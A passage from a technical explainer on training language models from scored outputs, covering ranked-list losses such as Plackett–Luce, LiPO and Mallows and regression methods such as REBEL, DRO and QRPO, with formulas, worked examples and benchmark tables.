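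Pairs with similar scores may matter more as a policy improves. A policy that never writes threatening notes learns little from comparing A with C, and its remaining mistakes look more like the difference between A and B. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) follows this order when training models to reason. The first phase compares the best strategy for a problem with the alternatives. The second compares attempts that use the same strategy and favours pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.15.

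A cutoff that works on one dataset may not work on another. *ξ-DPO* (2026) sets its margin from the spread of reward gaps in the data, and the margin that covered 99.9% of pairs was 0.45 for a Mistral dataset and 0.90 for a Llama 3 one. The noise in the scores is a better starting point for a cutoff than a fixed number of points. Scoring some outputs twice shows how large a gap can arise by chance, and a developer can treat pairs with gaps well above that size as real wins, provided the scorer has no systematic error.

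## Losses over ranked lists

If a scorer rates five outputs for one prompt, the scores rank all five. Pairwise training often uses only the best and worst outputs. A list loss trains on the whole ranking, or at least the top of it.

Most list losses need a strict order, so tied scores are a problem. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) found exact ties in 11.5% of their lists of five because they ran the reward model at low numerical precision.

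### Choose the best, remove it, choose the next

The usual probability model for rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices. A rater picks the best of k outputs, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. At each step, the chance of picking an output is proportional to the exponential of its score. With the outputs numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

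$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_k\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{\,r(x,y_j)}}$$

With k = 2 there is only one choice, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The neighbour notes A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0, whose exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. The rater picks A first with probability 20.1/28.5, or 71%, and then picks B over C with probability 7.4/8.4, or 88%. The order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 62%. The next most likely order is B, A, C at 25%, and the reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of 1%. The probabilities of the orders that put A above B add up to 73%, the same as in the Bradley–Terry model.

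Splitting the ranking into three pairs isn't quite equivalent, because three independent Bradley–Terry comparisons of these notes would form a cycle 6% of the time, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

We get a training loss by replacing each score with the policy's implicit reward and taking the negative logarithm. Every term in a fraction contains the same β log Z(x), so the partition function cancels as it does in DPO. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses this list version of DPO to train models on ranked chains of captions.

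The loss depends only on the order of the scores. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO* that it treats a list scored 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one scored 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. As with pairs, if the scorer always gives the same order, the loss keeps falling as the implicit rewards move apart.

A complete ranking is less reliable than any one of the choices that make it up. Ranking five items takes four choices, and if each is right 80% of the time, the whole ranking is right only 41% of the time. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the ranking itself as uncertain.

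### Weighting positions and gaps

Early list methods mostly reduced the list to pairs. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, gave each output a score p, its mean token log-probability under the policy, and used the loss

$$\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)\;-\;\log\pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

The loss has two parts. The first penalises every pair that the policy ranks wrongly, and is zero once the order is right. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the best output. The loss uses neither the size of the reward gaps nor a reference policy.

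For each prompt, Yuan and colleagues combined four outputs sampled from the initial model with two from an existing dataset, and a reward model ranked the six. The trained 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's average reward. Human raters preferred it to PPO in 27% of comparisons and preferred PPO in 25%, with the rest tied.

LiPO brought in ideas from search engines, where researchers had spent years learning to rank documents. Its best loss, LiPO-λ, is a weighted version of DPO over all the pairs in a list:

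$$\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\;\Big|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\Big|\;\log\big(1+e^{-(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)}\big)$$

Here ψ is an output's score between 0 and 1, and τ is its current position when the list is sorted by the policy's implicit rewards. The first factor measures the score gap. If the positions are the same, the best and worst outputs in a list scored 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 get about 50 times the weight of those in a list scored 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The second factor favours the top of the list, so a pair in positions 1 and 2 gets about 21 times the weight of a pair in positions 7 and 8 with the same scores.

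Liu and colleagues sampled eight outputs per prompt, had a reward model compare them in pairs, and used each output's average win probability as its score. On a dialogue dataset, LiPO-λ's answers beat the dataset's own in 47.9% of comparisons, according to a language-model judge, against 44.8% for DPO on all pairs and 43.3% for the Plackett–Luce loss. On summaries the three were much closer, at 68.3%, 67.1% and 67.1%, but human raters picked LiPO-λ's summary as the best of the three 40% of the time, against 19% and 16% for the other two. Training on the full order alone brought no gain over pairs, so LiPO-λ's advantage seems to come from its weights.

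### Choosing only the top one or two

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) generalises the construction to ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO). RCPO can use any suitable economic model of how people choose from a set of options. It replaces the options' values with the implicit rewards and maximises the probability of the observed choices. The data can be a full ranking, only the best output, or the top few in order.

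Plackett–Luce and Mallows-RMJ are two choice models that have been tested for ranked lists. Mallows-RMJ uses only the outputs' positions in the ranking. Each output's probability of being chosen as the best is a constant φ times that of the output ranked just above it. With φ = 0.5, a rater choosing among three outputs ranked A, B, C picks them with probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%, whatever the gaps between their scores.

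For a choice of the best output y_w, the Mallows loss is

$$-\log\phi(x)\sum_{i\neq w}\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_w)$$

The sum is a smoothed count of the outputs that the policy ranks above the winner. The factor in front gives more weight to prompts with less disagreement, which Tang and Feng estimate from how certain a language model's next-token predictions are. For the top two of five, the sum becomes

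$$4\,\sigma(\hat r_2-\hat r_1)+\sum_{j=3}^{5}\sigma(\hat r_j-\hat r_2)$$

Mallows and DPO differ most on pairs where the policy strongly prefers the loser. If the loser's implicit reward is 5 higher than the winner's, DPO's weight is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. The Mallows weight is 0.007, compared with a maximum of 0.25 when the rewards are equal. The small Mallows weight limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also means the policy learns little from the pairs it ranks worst.

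For the experiments, the model to be trained generated five answers to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model ranked the answers. The table gives win rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini judged AlpacaEval, and two judges scored Arena-Hard.

| Loss | Data from each list | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
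|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best and worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Plackett–Luce | Best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Plackett–Luce | Top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows | Best and worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows | Best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows | Top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

The top-two Mallows loss leads DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval, but training on pairs with the Mallows loss already gives about two thirds of that lead. Correcting for length reduces the lead to less than a point, and SimPO, a pairwise method that needs no reference policy, then scores higher than the Mallows loss, at 44.2%. The Arena-Hard lead disappears when GPT-5-mini is the judge. On Gemma-2-9B the lead remains with that judge, at 51.0% to 49.4%, but the confidence intervals overlap. These results are therefore weaker evidence for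 training on lists than they first appear.

Longer rankings didn't clearly help. Ranking the top three and top four of five responses gave AlpacaEval win rates of 52.6% and 51.1%. Running DPO on every pair implied by the top-two ranking gave 38.5%, which was worse than using only the best and worst responses, and took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. But Liu and colleagues had found that DPO improved with more pairs per prompt, so the value of extra pairs probably depends on the data and the training settings.

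### A separate push for each rank

Haldar and colleagues divide the outputs of many lists into a preferred pile and a less preferred pile, instead of modelling choices. Most high-ranked outputs go in the first pile and most low-ranked ones in the second. They then train the implicit reward to distinguish the two piles, in a way that depends on which f-divergence they use. The f-divergences are a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, and include the KL divergence.

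In a list of five, the shares of the preferred pile by rank are B = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The shares of the other pile are A = 0, 0.04, 0.13, 0.29 and 0.54. The two most successful versions of the loss then simplify to

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TV}}=-\tfrac12\sum_i (B_i-A_i)\,\sigma(\hat r_i),\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{RKL}}=\sum_i\big(B_i\,e^{-\hat r_i}+A_i\,\hat r_i\big)$$

for total variation and reverse KL. Each output has its own term, so raising the best output's probability always lowers the loss. With two outputs, the method reduces to an earlier pairwise one.

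These losses use only ranks, so we can compare how each one pushes the five outputs' log-probabilities at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. In the table, we scale each loss's push on the best output to 1.

| Loss | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| DPO, all ten pairs | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Plackett–Luce, full order | 1 | 0.69 | 0.27 | −0.35 | −1.60 |
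| Plackett–Luce, top two | 1 | 0.69 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Mallows, top two | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total variation or reverse KL | 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 | −0.47 | −1.36 |

The loss over the full Plackett–Luce order lowers the worst output's score the most, because that output is ranked below another in every round. The Mallows loss at first lowers the second-best output's score, because being ranked below the best output counts four times as much as being ranked above any one of the others.

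Training with the divergence losses starts much as it does with Plackett–Luce but leads to a different end point. If every output kept the same rank throughout the data, reverse KL would settle the implicit rewards of the second, third and fourth outputs at log(B/A), which is 2.0, 0.4 and −1.1 respectively. Total variation would raise the implicit rewards of the first three without limit. Haldar and colleagues prove that at the optimum a better output never has a lower implicit reward than a worse one, but the two can be tied, as the top three can be under total variation.

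The training data came from 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with answers from five generators of different strength, scored by a Skywork reward model. Filtering kept only lists in which neighbouring scores differed by at least 0.5, which left 1,675 lists for training. The score gaps were used to select lists but not to weight them.

The opponent in their AlpacaEval tests was the same model before training, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. Win rates in per cent were:

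| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| Reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| Mallows | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |

The lead over the older list losses is large for the smaller models, but the opponents had no instruction training, which makes them easy to beat, and the win rates are not corrected for length. A policy could also learn much of the ranking just by recognising the smallest generator's style, because that model's answer came last on 80% of prompts before filtering.

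### Turning scores into a target distribution

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, keep the size of the gaps by computing how probable each candidate ought to be. They start from the policy's current distribution over the candidates, p, which they get from mean token log-probabilities. The target is

$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\eta r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta r_j/\tau}}$$

where τ is a temperature and η sets the step size. Training then minimises the cross-entropy −∑ q_i log p_i, which moves p towards q.

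This target is the solution of the KL-penalised objective restricted to the list, with τ/η as β. The partition function is now a sum over a few candidates, so the software can compute it directly. If p is 20%, 50% and 30% for the neighbour notes and η/τ = 1, the target is 50%, 46% and 4%, the same as the earlier optimum at β = 1. But the next update starts from the new policy, so if the policy reaches the first target, the second is 75%, 25% and 0.3%, which is the optimum at β = 0.5. Repeated updates therefore have the same effect as shrinking the penalty, and no fixed reference policy limits how far the model can move.

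Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the gaps makes the method more sensitive to badly calibrated scores. An earlier loss of this kind, which made each output's target proportional to its score, also did poorly in LiPO's tests. Its win rate against the dataset's own summaries was 75% under the reward model, compared with 89% for DPO on all pairs. Proportional targets are nearly flat when the scores are similar, whereas DDO-RM's exponential can produce sharper ones.

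So far, the evidence for DDO-RM is slight. The only experiment used two candidates per prompt and a model with 410 million parameters. On held-out pairs, the policy trained with DDO-RM gave the preferred answer the higher mean log-probability 56.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for DPO. DDO-RM also learned from a reward model, which DPO did not have.

### Does the trained policy rank outputs as its data did?

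Even 56% is not far above chance. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already found this pattern in larger models. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred output the higher probability. Most of the models they tested, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, scored below 60% on common datasets. On one validation set, four models scored 53% to 54% when probabilities were corrected for length and 40% to 42% when they were not. Three of them would typically have reached 97% or more if the training objective had been perfectly optimised.

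Much of the shortfall comes from the reference policy. If it makes the losing output e^c times as probable as the winner, the trained policy ranks the two correctly only once the margin between their implicit rewards reaches βc. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, which is quite possible for long outputs, the margin must reach 2, so the DPO loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.13. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the model's wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest.

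Low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that training failed, because even the optimal policy can give a higher-scoring sequence a lower probability, as with the neighbour notes at β = 5. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

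Haldar and colleagues repeated the test with list losses, using mean log-probabilities to rank five answers to each held-out prompt. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order and the share of lists with all five answers in the right order. Chance is 50% for pairs and 0.8% for lists.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B, pairs | Qwen 1.5B, lists | Qwen 7B, pairs | Qwen 7B, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
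| None | 48.6% | 1.4% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Plackett–Luce | 52.2% | 2.4% | 68.5% | 4.4% |
| Mallows | 51.9% | 2.4% | 69.1% | 4.3% |
| Reverse KL | 56.6% | 2.8% | 69.8% | 5.1% |
| Total variation | 55.4% | 2.9% | 70.0% | 4.8% |

Training on ranked lists improves ranking only slightly. The larger model ranked the answers better before training than the smaller one did after it, and even the best policy got the complete order right only about one time in twenty. Using lists instead of pairs made an even smaller difference. After the same number of training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's rank correlation rose from 0.439 to 0.453 with Plackett–Luce and to 0.448 with pairwise DPO.

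The policy that ranked outputs most accurately did not always generate the best ones. For Qwen 1.5B, reverse KL ordered more pairs correctly than total variation, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 11 points lower. A developer who needs to rank finished outputs should therefore keep the scorer rather than rely on the trained policy's probabilities.

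## Training the model to match the score directly

A score is a number, so it can serve as the target of an ordinary regression. A regression method calculates how far an output's probability should move from the reference, then minimises the squared error between that target and the policy's actual movement, rather than predicting which of two outputs won. This is straightforward for the difference between two outputs, but a single output requires a value for the partition function Z(x), and the main methods differ in how they obtain it.

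### Fitting the difference between two scores

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, keep DPO's pairs of outputs but replace the label with the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{REBEL}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here π_t is the policy at the start of the current round of training. Z(x) cancels from the difference, as in DPO.

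The neighbour notes A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0, so the target margin is 1 between A and B and 3 between A and C. MMPO's soft labels lead to the same margins, but REBEL's squared loss pushes harder on wide gaps. At the start of training, REBEL's push on A and C is three times as strong as on A and B, while MMPO's is about twice as strong. This makes REBEL more vulnerable to outlier scores. If a faulty scorer gives A a 300, the target margin between A and B becomes 298 and the pair dominates its batch, whereas the weight of a DPO pair never exceeds 1.

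In each round, the current policy generates one output per prompt, and a second output comes from the same policy or a stored dataset. Regression on the scored pairs then updates the policy, which becomes π_t for the next round. If the regression fitted every pair exactly, each round would multiply the old probabilities by a factor proportional to e^{r/β}.

Gao and colleagues designed REBEL as a simpler replacement for PPO. PPO keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic that predicts scores, which REBEL doesn't need. In their tests, REBEL beat PPO and DPO at summarising posts with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained with it reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

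### How both probabilities can fall

REBEL's loss for notes A and B is zero if their implicit rewards are 1 and 0, but also if they are −9 and −10, which at β = 1 would make both notes thousands of times less probable than before. DPO's loss also stays the same when both rewards fall by the same amount. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They suggest that the drift tends to be downward because a trained model gives sensible answers much higher probabilities than random text, so forgetting mostly lowers them. Once the gap between winner and loser is wide, DPO's gradient is almost zero and does little to restore either probability, and the lost probability goes to outputs that nobody has scored.

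In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove that if a model has settled at a well-behaved local minimum of the DPO loss, adding one more comparison in which y beats z, with a very small weight, cannot shrink the gap between their implicit rewards. They also prove that for squared losses of REBEL's form, slightly raising a pair's target gap cannot narrow the fitted gap.

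A gradient step on a pair widens the gap between the two outputs' implicit rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner becomes more probable or the loser less probable, because the same parameters produce both. The step moves the parameters in the direction of the winner's gradient minus the loser's. Take a toy model with two parameters, where the gradient of the implicit reward is (1, 0) for the winner and (2, 1) for the loser. The step is then in the direction (−1, −1), which changes the winner's implicit reward by −1 and the loser's by −3. The gap grows by 2, but the winner becomes less probable.

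Bareilles and colleagues give a sufficient condition for each score to move the right way, but the condition involves a matrix with a row for every possible response, and they think it is highly unlikely to hold for a language model. When they trained six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, the winner's score rose on some steps and fell on others, as did the loser's.

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO uses its data. They show that over all possible pairs, DPO's loss has the same gradient as

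$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{Ber}\big(\tfrac12\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Ber}\big(\sigma(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)\big)\Big)$$

where s(y) is the output's win rate minus one half, and Ber(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p. The first term raises outputs that win more than half their comparisons and lowers the rest. The second charges the policy whenever two implicit rewards differ, whatever the labels. Taken over every possible output, this charge pins down the absolute probabilities. Ordinary DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, where lowering both outputs together costs nothing.

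PRO restores the missing part of the penalty by treating all unlabelled outputs as a single output. The probability of this combined output is one minus the total probability of the labelled outputs, so computing it requires no extra sampling. If both labelled outputs become less probable, each differs from the combined output, and the penalty increases.

With β = 0.1 and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and its win rate dropped, while answer length and win rate stayed steady with PRO. The gap narrows when each method uses its best β. With those settings, a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 20.2% with PRO and 18.4% with DPO. The difference was larger on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where PRO scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2%. PRO also accepts single outputs with ratings,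 using each rating minus the average in place of s(y).

### A target for a single output

A more direct remedy is to give each output its own target. Nothing cancels Z(x) now, so it stays in the loss:

$$\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

For the neighbour notes at β = 1, the targets are the implicit rewards of the optimal policy: 0.92, −0.08 and −2.08. Note A should become 2.5 times as probable and note C one eighth as probable, and the loss penalises any further fall in C's probability. The loss can also train the model on A alone, without a second output for comparison.

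The difficulty is that Z(x) has to be right. If we left it out, the target for A would be 3. The reference policy writes A 20% of the time, so A's new probability would have to be 0.2 × e³, or about 400%, which is impossible.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, but it is also an average over the reference policy's samples:

$$Z(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

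So one could sample some outputs, score them and average the exponentials. Matrenok and colleagues calculated how many samples this would take if the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For large n, the estimate of β log Z(x) from n samples has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}$$

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 100, so n has to be around e¹⁰⁰ for the error to be manageable. They estimate this as roughly 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt, though e¹⁰⁰ is closer to 10⁴³.

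The number is so large because the average depends on outputs that almost never appear. At β = 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies an output's contribution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Most of the average comes from outputs that score about ten standard deviations above the mean, and only about one sample in 10²³ scores that high. Scores without a long upper tail need fewer samples. For a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests passed, about 5,500 samples would meet the same standard at β = 0.1 even in the worst case, which is still a lot for every prompt in a dataset.

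### Learning Z(x), or summing it over the data

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, describe how an earlier method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), learns the missing term. DRO trains a second network, V(x), to predict β log Z(x) from the prompt, and fits it together with the policy:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

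The two networks can compensate for each other's errors. If the dataset has one output per prompt, V(x) could copy its score, which would bring the loss to zero before the policy had learned anything. With two outputs per prompt and a V(x) that can take any value, the best V(x) is the average over the two outputs of r minus the implicit reward. Substituting this into the loss gives REBEL's loss divided by eight, so the absolute probabilities are undetermined again. DRO therefore controls them only to the extent that V(x) generalises from other prompts. Faye and colleagues criticise the joint training as unstable.

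Their own method, Reward Partitioning Optimisation, has no second network. It computes Z(x) from the outputs that the dataset already contains for the prompt:

$$\hat Z(x)=\sum_{j}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y_j)/\beta}$$

If the dataset contains all three neighbour notes, this is exact. If it contains only B and C, their target probabilities are 92.5% and 7.5%, and A's is zero. If it contains only C, the target is to write that threatening note every time.

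Real datasets are always in this position, because a handful of outputs accounts for almost none of the reference policy's probability. Suppose a prompt has two stored answers with scores of 1 and −1, each with a reference probability of one in a trillion. At β = 1 the targets are 88% and 12%, so even the bad answer's target is about a hundred billion times its reference probability. Training towards these targets is closer to imitating the stored answers in proportion to their quality than to solving the KL-penalised objective. Faye and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be inaccurate when the data lack diverse or high-quality responses.

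Imitation can still work well if the stored answers are good. With Flan-T5 models of 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, Reward Partitioning Optimisation beat DRO in 83% to 85% of comparisons scored by a Mistral judge and 65% to 75% of those scored by a Llama judge. Its win rates over a model with only supervised fine-tuning were almost the same as those over DRO, so DRO training may have had little effect in these runs. All methods used β = 1, which may not suit them equally.

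### Changing the score so that Z(x) is known

Matrenok and colleagues change the score so that Z(x) doesn't have to be estimated. Z(x) depends only on the distribution of scores among the reference policy's outputs, so it is known whenever that distribution is known. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimisation (QRPO), uses the quantile reward defined earlier, which is the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than the given output.

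The quantile of a random reference output is uniform between 0 and 1. If t is the score that a share α of reference outputs do not exceed, then an output has a quantile of at most α exactly when its score is at most t, which happens with probability α. The average of the exponentials therefore becomes a simple integral:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{\,q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

This is the same for every prompt, every scorer and every reference policy. The same integral can be used to check SPPO's approximation of log Z by η/2. If the judge always picks the higher of two distinct scores, the exact value is log((e^η − 1)/η). At η = 1 this is 0.54, compared with the approximate value of 0.5, but at η = 10 it is 7.7, compared with 5.

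QRPO puts the quantile q and the exact Z into the loss for a single output:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(q(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

For the small values of β used in practice, the middle term is very close to 1 + β log β, which avoids computing a huge exponential. Here is one training example with β = 0.1:

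1. Before training, the reference policy writes 20 answers to the prompt and the scorer rates them.
2. The scorer also rates the training answer, which may come from any source. Of the 20 reference scores, 19 are no higher, so its quantile is 0.95.
3. Z is 0.1 × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 2,203, and β log Z is 0.77.
4. The target is 0.95 − 0.77 = 0.18. Dividing by β gives a log ratio of 1.8, so the answer should become about 6 times as probable as it was.
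5. Training starts with a log ratio of zero and a loss of 0.18², or 0.032. Each step raises the answer's log-probability in proportion to the remaining error, and would lower it if the log ratio went past 1.8.

At β = 0.1, an answer with a quantile of 0.5 has a target of −0.27 and should become about one fifteenth as probable. Only answers above the 0.77 quantile gain probability, which is the top 23% of outputs if the training data come from the reference policy. That share falls to 5% at β = 0.01 and about 1% at β = 0.001.

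### Why the optimum resembles best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. An output whose score is at quantile q is kept only if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability q^{N−1}. Any of the N draws could be the one kept, so best-of-N multiplies the output's probability under the reference policy by N q^{N−1}.

The KL-penalised objective gives exactly this policy when the score is log q and β = 1/(N − 1), that is, N = 1/β + 1. QRPO uses q instead of log q. Near the top of the scale, log q is almost equal to q − 1, and subtracting a constant from every score does not change the optimal policy, so the two policies give good outputs almost the same probability. The table shows the factor by which each optimal policy multiplies an output's probability.

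| Quantile | QRPO, β = 0.1 | Best of 11 | QRPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 37 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 |

QRPO's target makes no output more than about 1/β times as probable as it is under the reference model. Like best-of-N, QRPO favours outputs whose scores are too high by mistake.

### Noise, ties and lost gaps

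The exact Z removes one source of noise, but the quantile is still estimated from n reference samples, with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For a true quantile of 0.95 and 20 samples, that is about 0.05. An error of this size changes the target probability by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.1, which is tolerable, but by a factor of about 130 at β = 0.01.

The formula for Z also assumes that ties are rare. Ties are common among the neighbour notes, because only three scores are possible. Their quantiles are 1, 0.8 and 0.3, and at β = 0.1 the formula would make A 10 times as probable, which is impossible because the reference policy already writes A 20% of the time. For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues derive a version that estimates how often each value occurs. For the notes, this version gives Z = 5,902 instead of 2,203, and target probabilities of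 75%, 25% and 0.1%.

Coding tasks can produce the same problem. If all 20 sampled programs fail every test, each has a quantile of 1, because none scores higher than any other. The standard formula then multiplies the probability of every failed program by 1/β. The version for discrete scores would leave their probabilities unchanged.

The quantile also discards the gaps between scores, as any win rate does. QRPO's target is absolute in that the loss does not need a second output for comparison, but the target measures only an output's rank among the reference policy's samples. REBEL, by contrast, preserves the gaps but does not determine the absolute probabilities.

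Matrenok and colleagues allow any increasing function f of the quantile q to replace it, provided the integral of e^{f(q)/β} from 0 to 1 is finite. For instance, a suitable f turns the uniform distribution into a bell curve, which widens the gaps at the extremes. But f is the same for every prompt, so the transformed quantile doesn't reflect whether a prompt's outputs differ a lot or a little in quality. The quantile also becomes less useful as the policy improves, because once most new outputs beat everything the reference policy writes, their quantiles are all near 1. The usual remedy is to make the improved policy the new reference and sample again.

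### QRPO in chat and code

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, training 225 models with each method. Of these, 216 were for chat, covering every combination of two starting models, two datasets, six ways of preparing the data and nine pairs of β and learning rate, and the other nine were for code. For chat, the reward model ArmoRM supplied the scores for REBEL and QRPO and most of the preference labels for DPO and SimPO. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, in per cent, of each method's best model, with the uncorrected win rate in brackets.

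| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 (53.7) | 39.4 (34.3) | 42.1 (49.8) | 38.8 (39.0) |
| SimPO | 49.2 (49.6) | 47.0 (39.2) | 44.0 (49.9) | 38.8 (34.8) |
| REBEL | 46.3 (45.5) | 39.5 (37.8) | 40.7 (46.5) | 31.5 (35.5) |
| QRPO | 50.6 (56.5) | 49.8 (65.6) | 44.4 (46.6) | 38.8 (36.7) |

QRPO leads on both Llama datasets but has no clear lead on Mistral. With Magpie-Air, QRPO's Mistral score is 0.4 points ahead of SimPO's after length correction, but about 3 points behind both SimPO's and DPO's without the correction. With UltraFeedback, QRPO ties with both after the correction, but DPO is ahead without it. Each configuration had only one training run, so the reported errors do not include variation between runs.

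Matrenok and colleagues trained for a single round with a fixed reference policy. In their tests, REBEL, which learns from the size of every gap, never clearly beat DPO after the length correction. Gao and colleagues got a different result, but they trained in repeated rounds with fresh samples.

The chat results are also a poor test of the case for absolute targets. On Magpie-Air, the best QRPO models for both Llama and Mistral used β = 0.0003 and a single reference sample per prompt. With one sample, the quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the training signal showed only whether each answer had scored at least as high as one reference answer. The target log ratio for a losing answer is about −3,300, so in practice training pushes its probability down without limit.

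At values of β from 0.0001 to 0.01, the preferred and rejected answers in an existing preference dataset both became less probable, which absolute targets were supposed to prevent. The theory predicts this, since the preferred answers had an average quantile of about 0.91, below the dividing line for such small β. At β = 0.1, the probability of the preferred answers rose and that of the rejected ones, which had an average quantile of 0.45, fell. Matrenok and colleagues report that runs with very small β improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply. For training on many tasks at once, they recommend a larger β and several rounds, each with a new reference policy.

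The number of reference samples QRPO needs depends on where the training answers come from. When the starting model generated them, results kept improving with more reference samples. When a stronger model generated them, as in Magpie-Air, one to three were enough because most of the answers scored higher than the reference samples.

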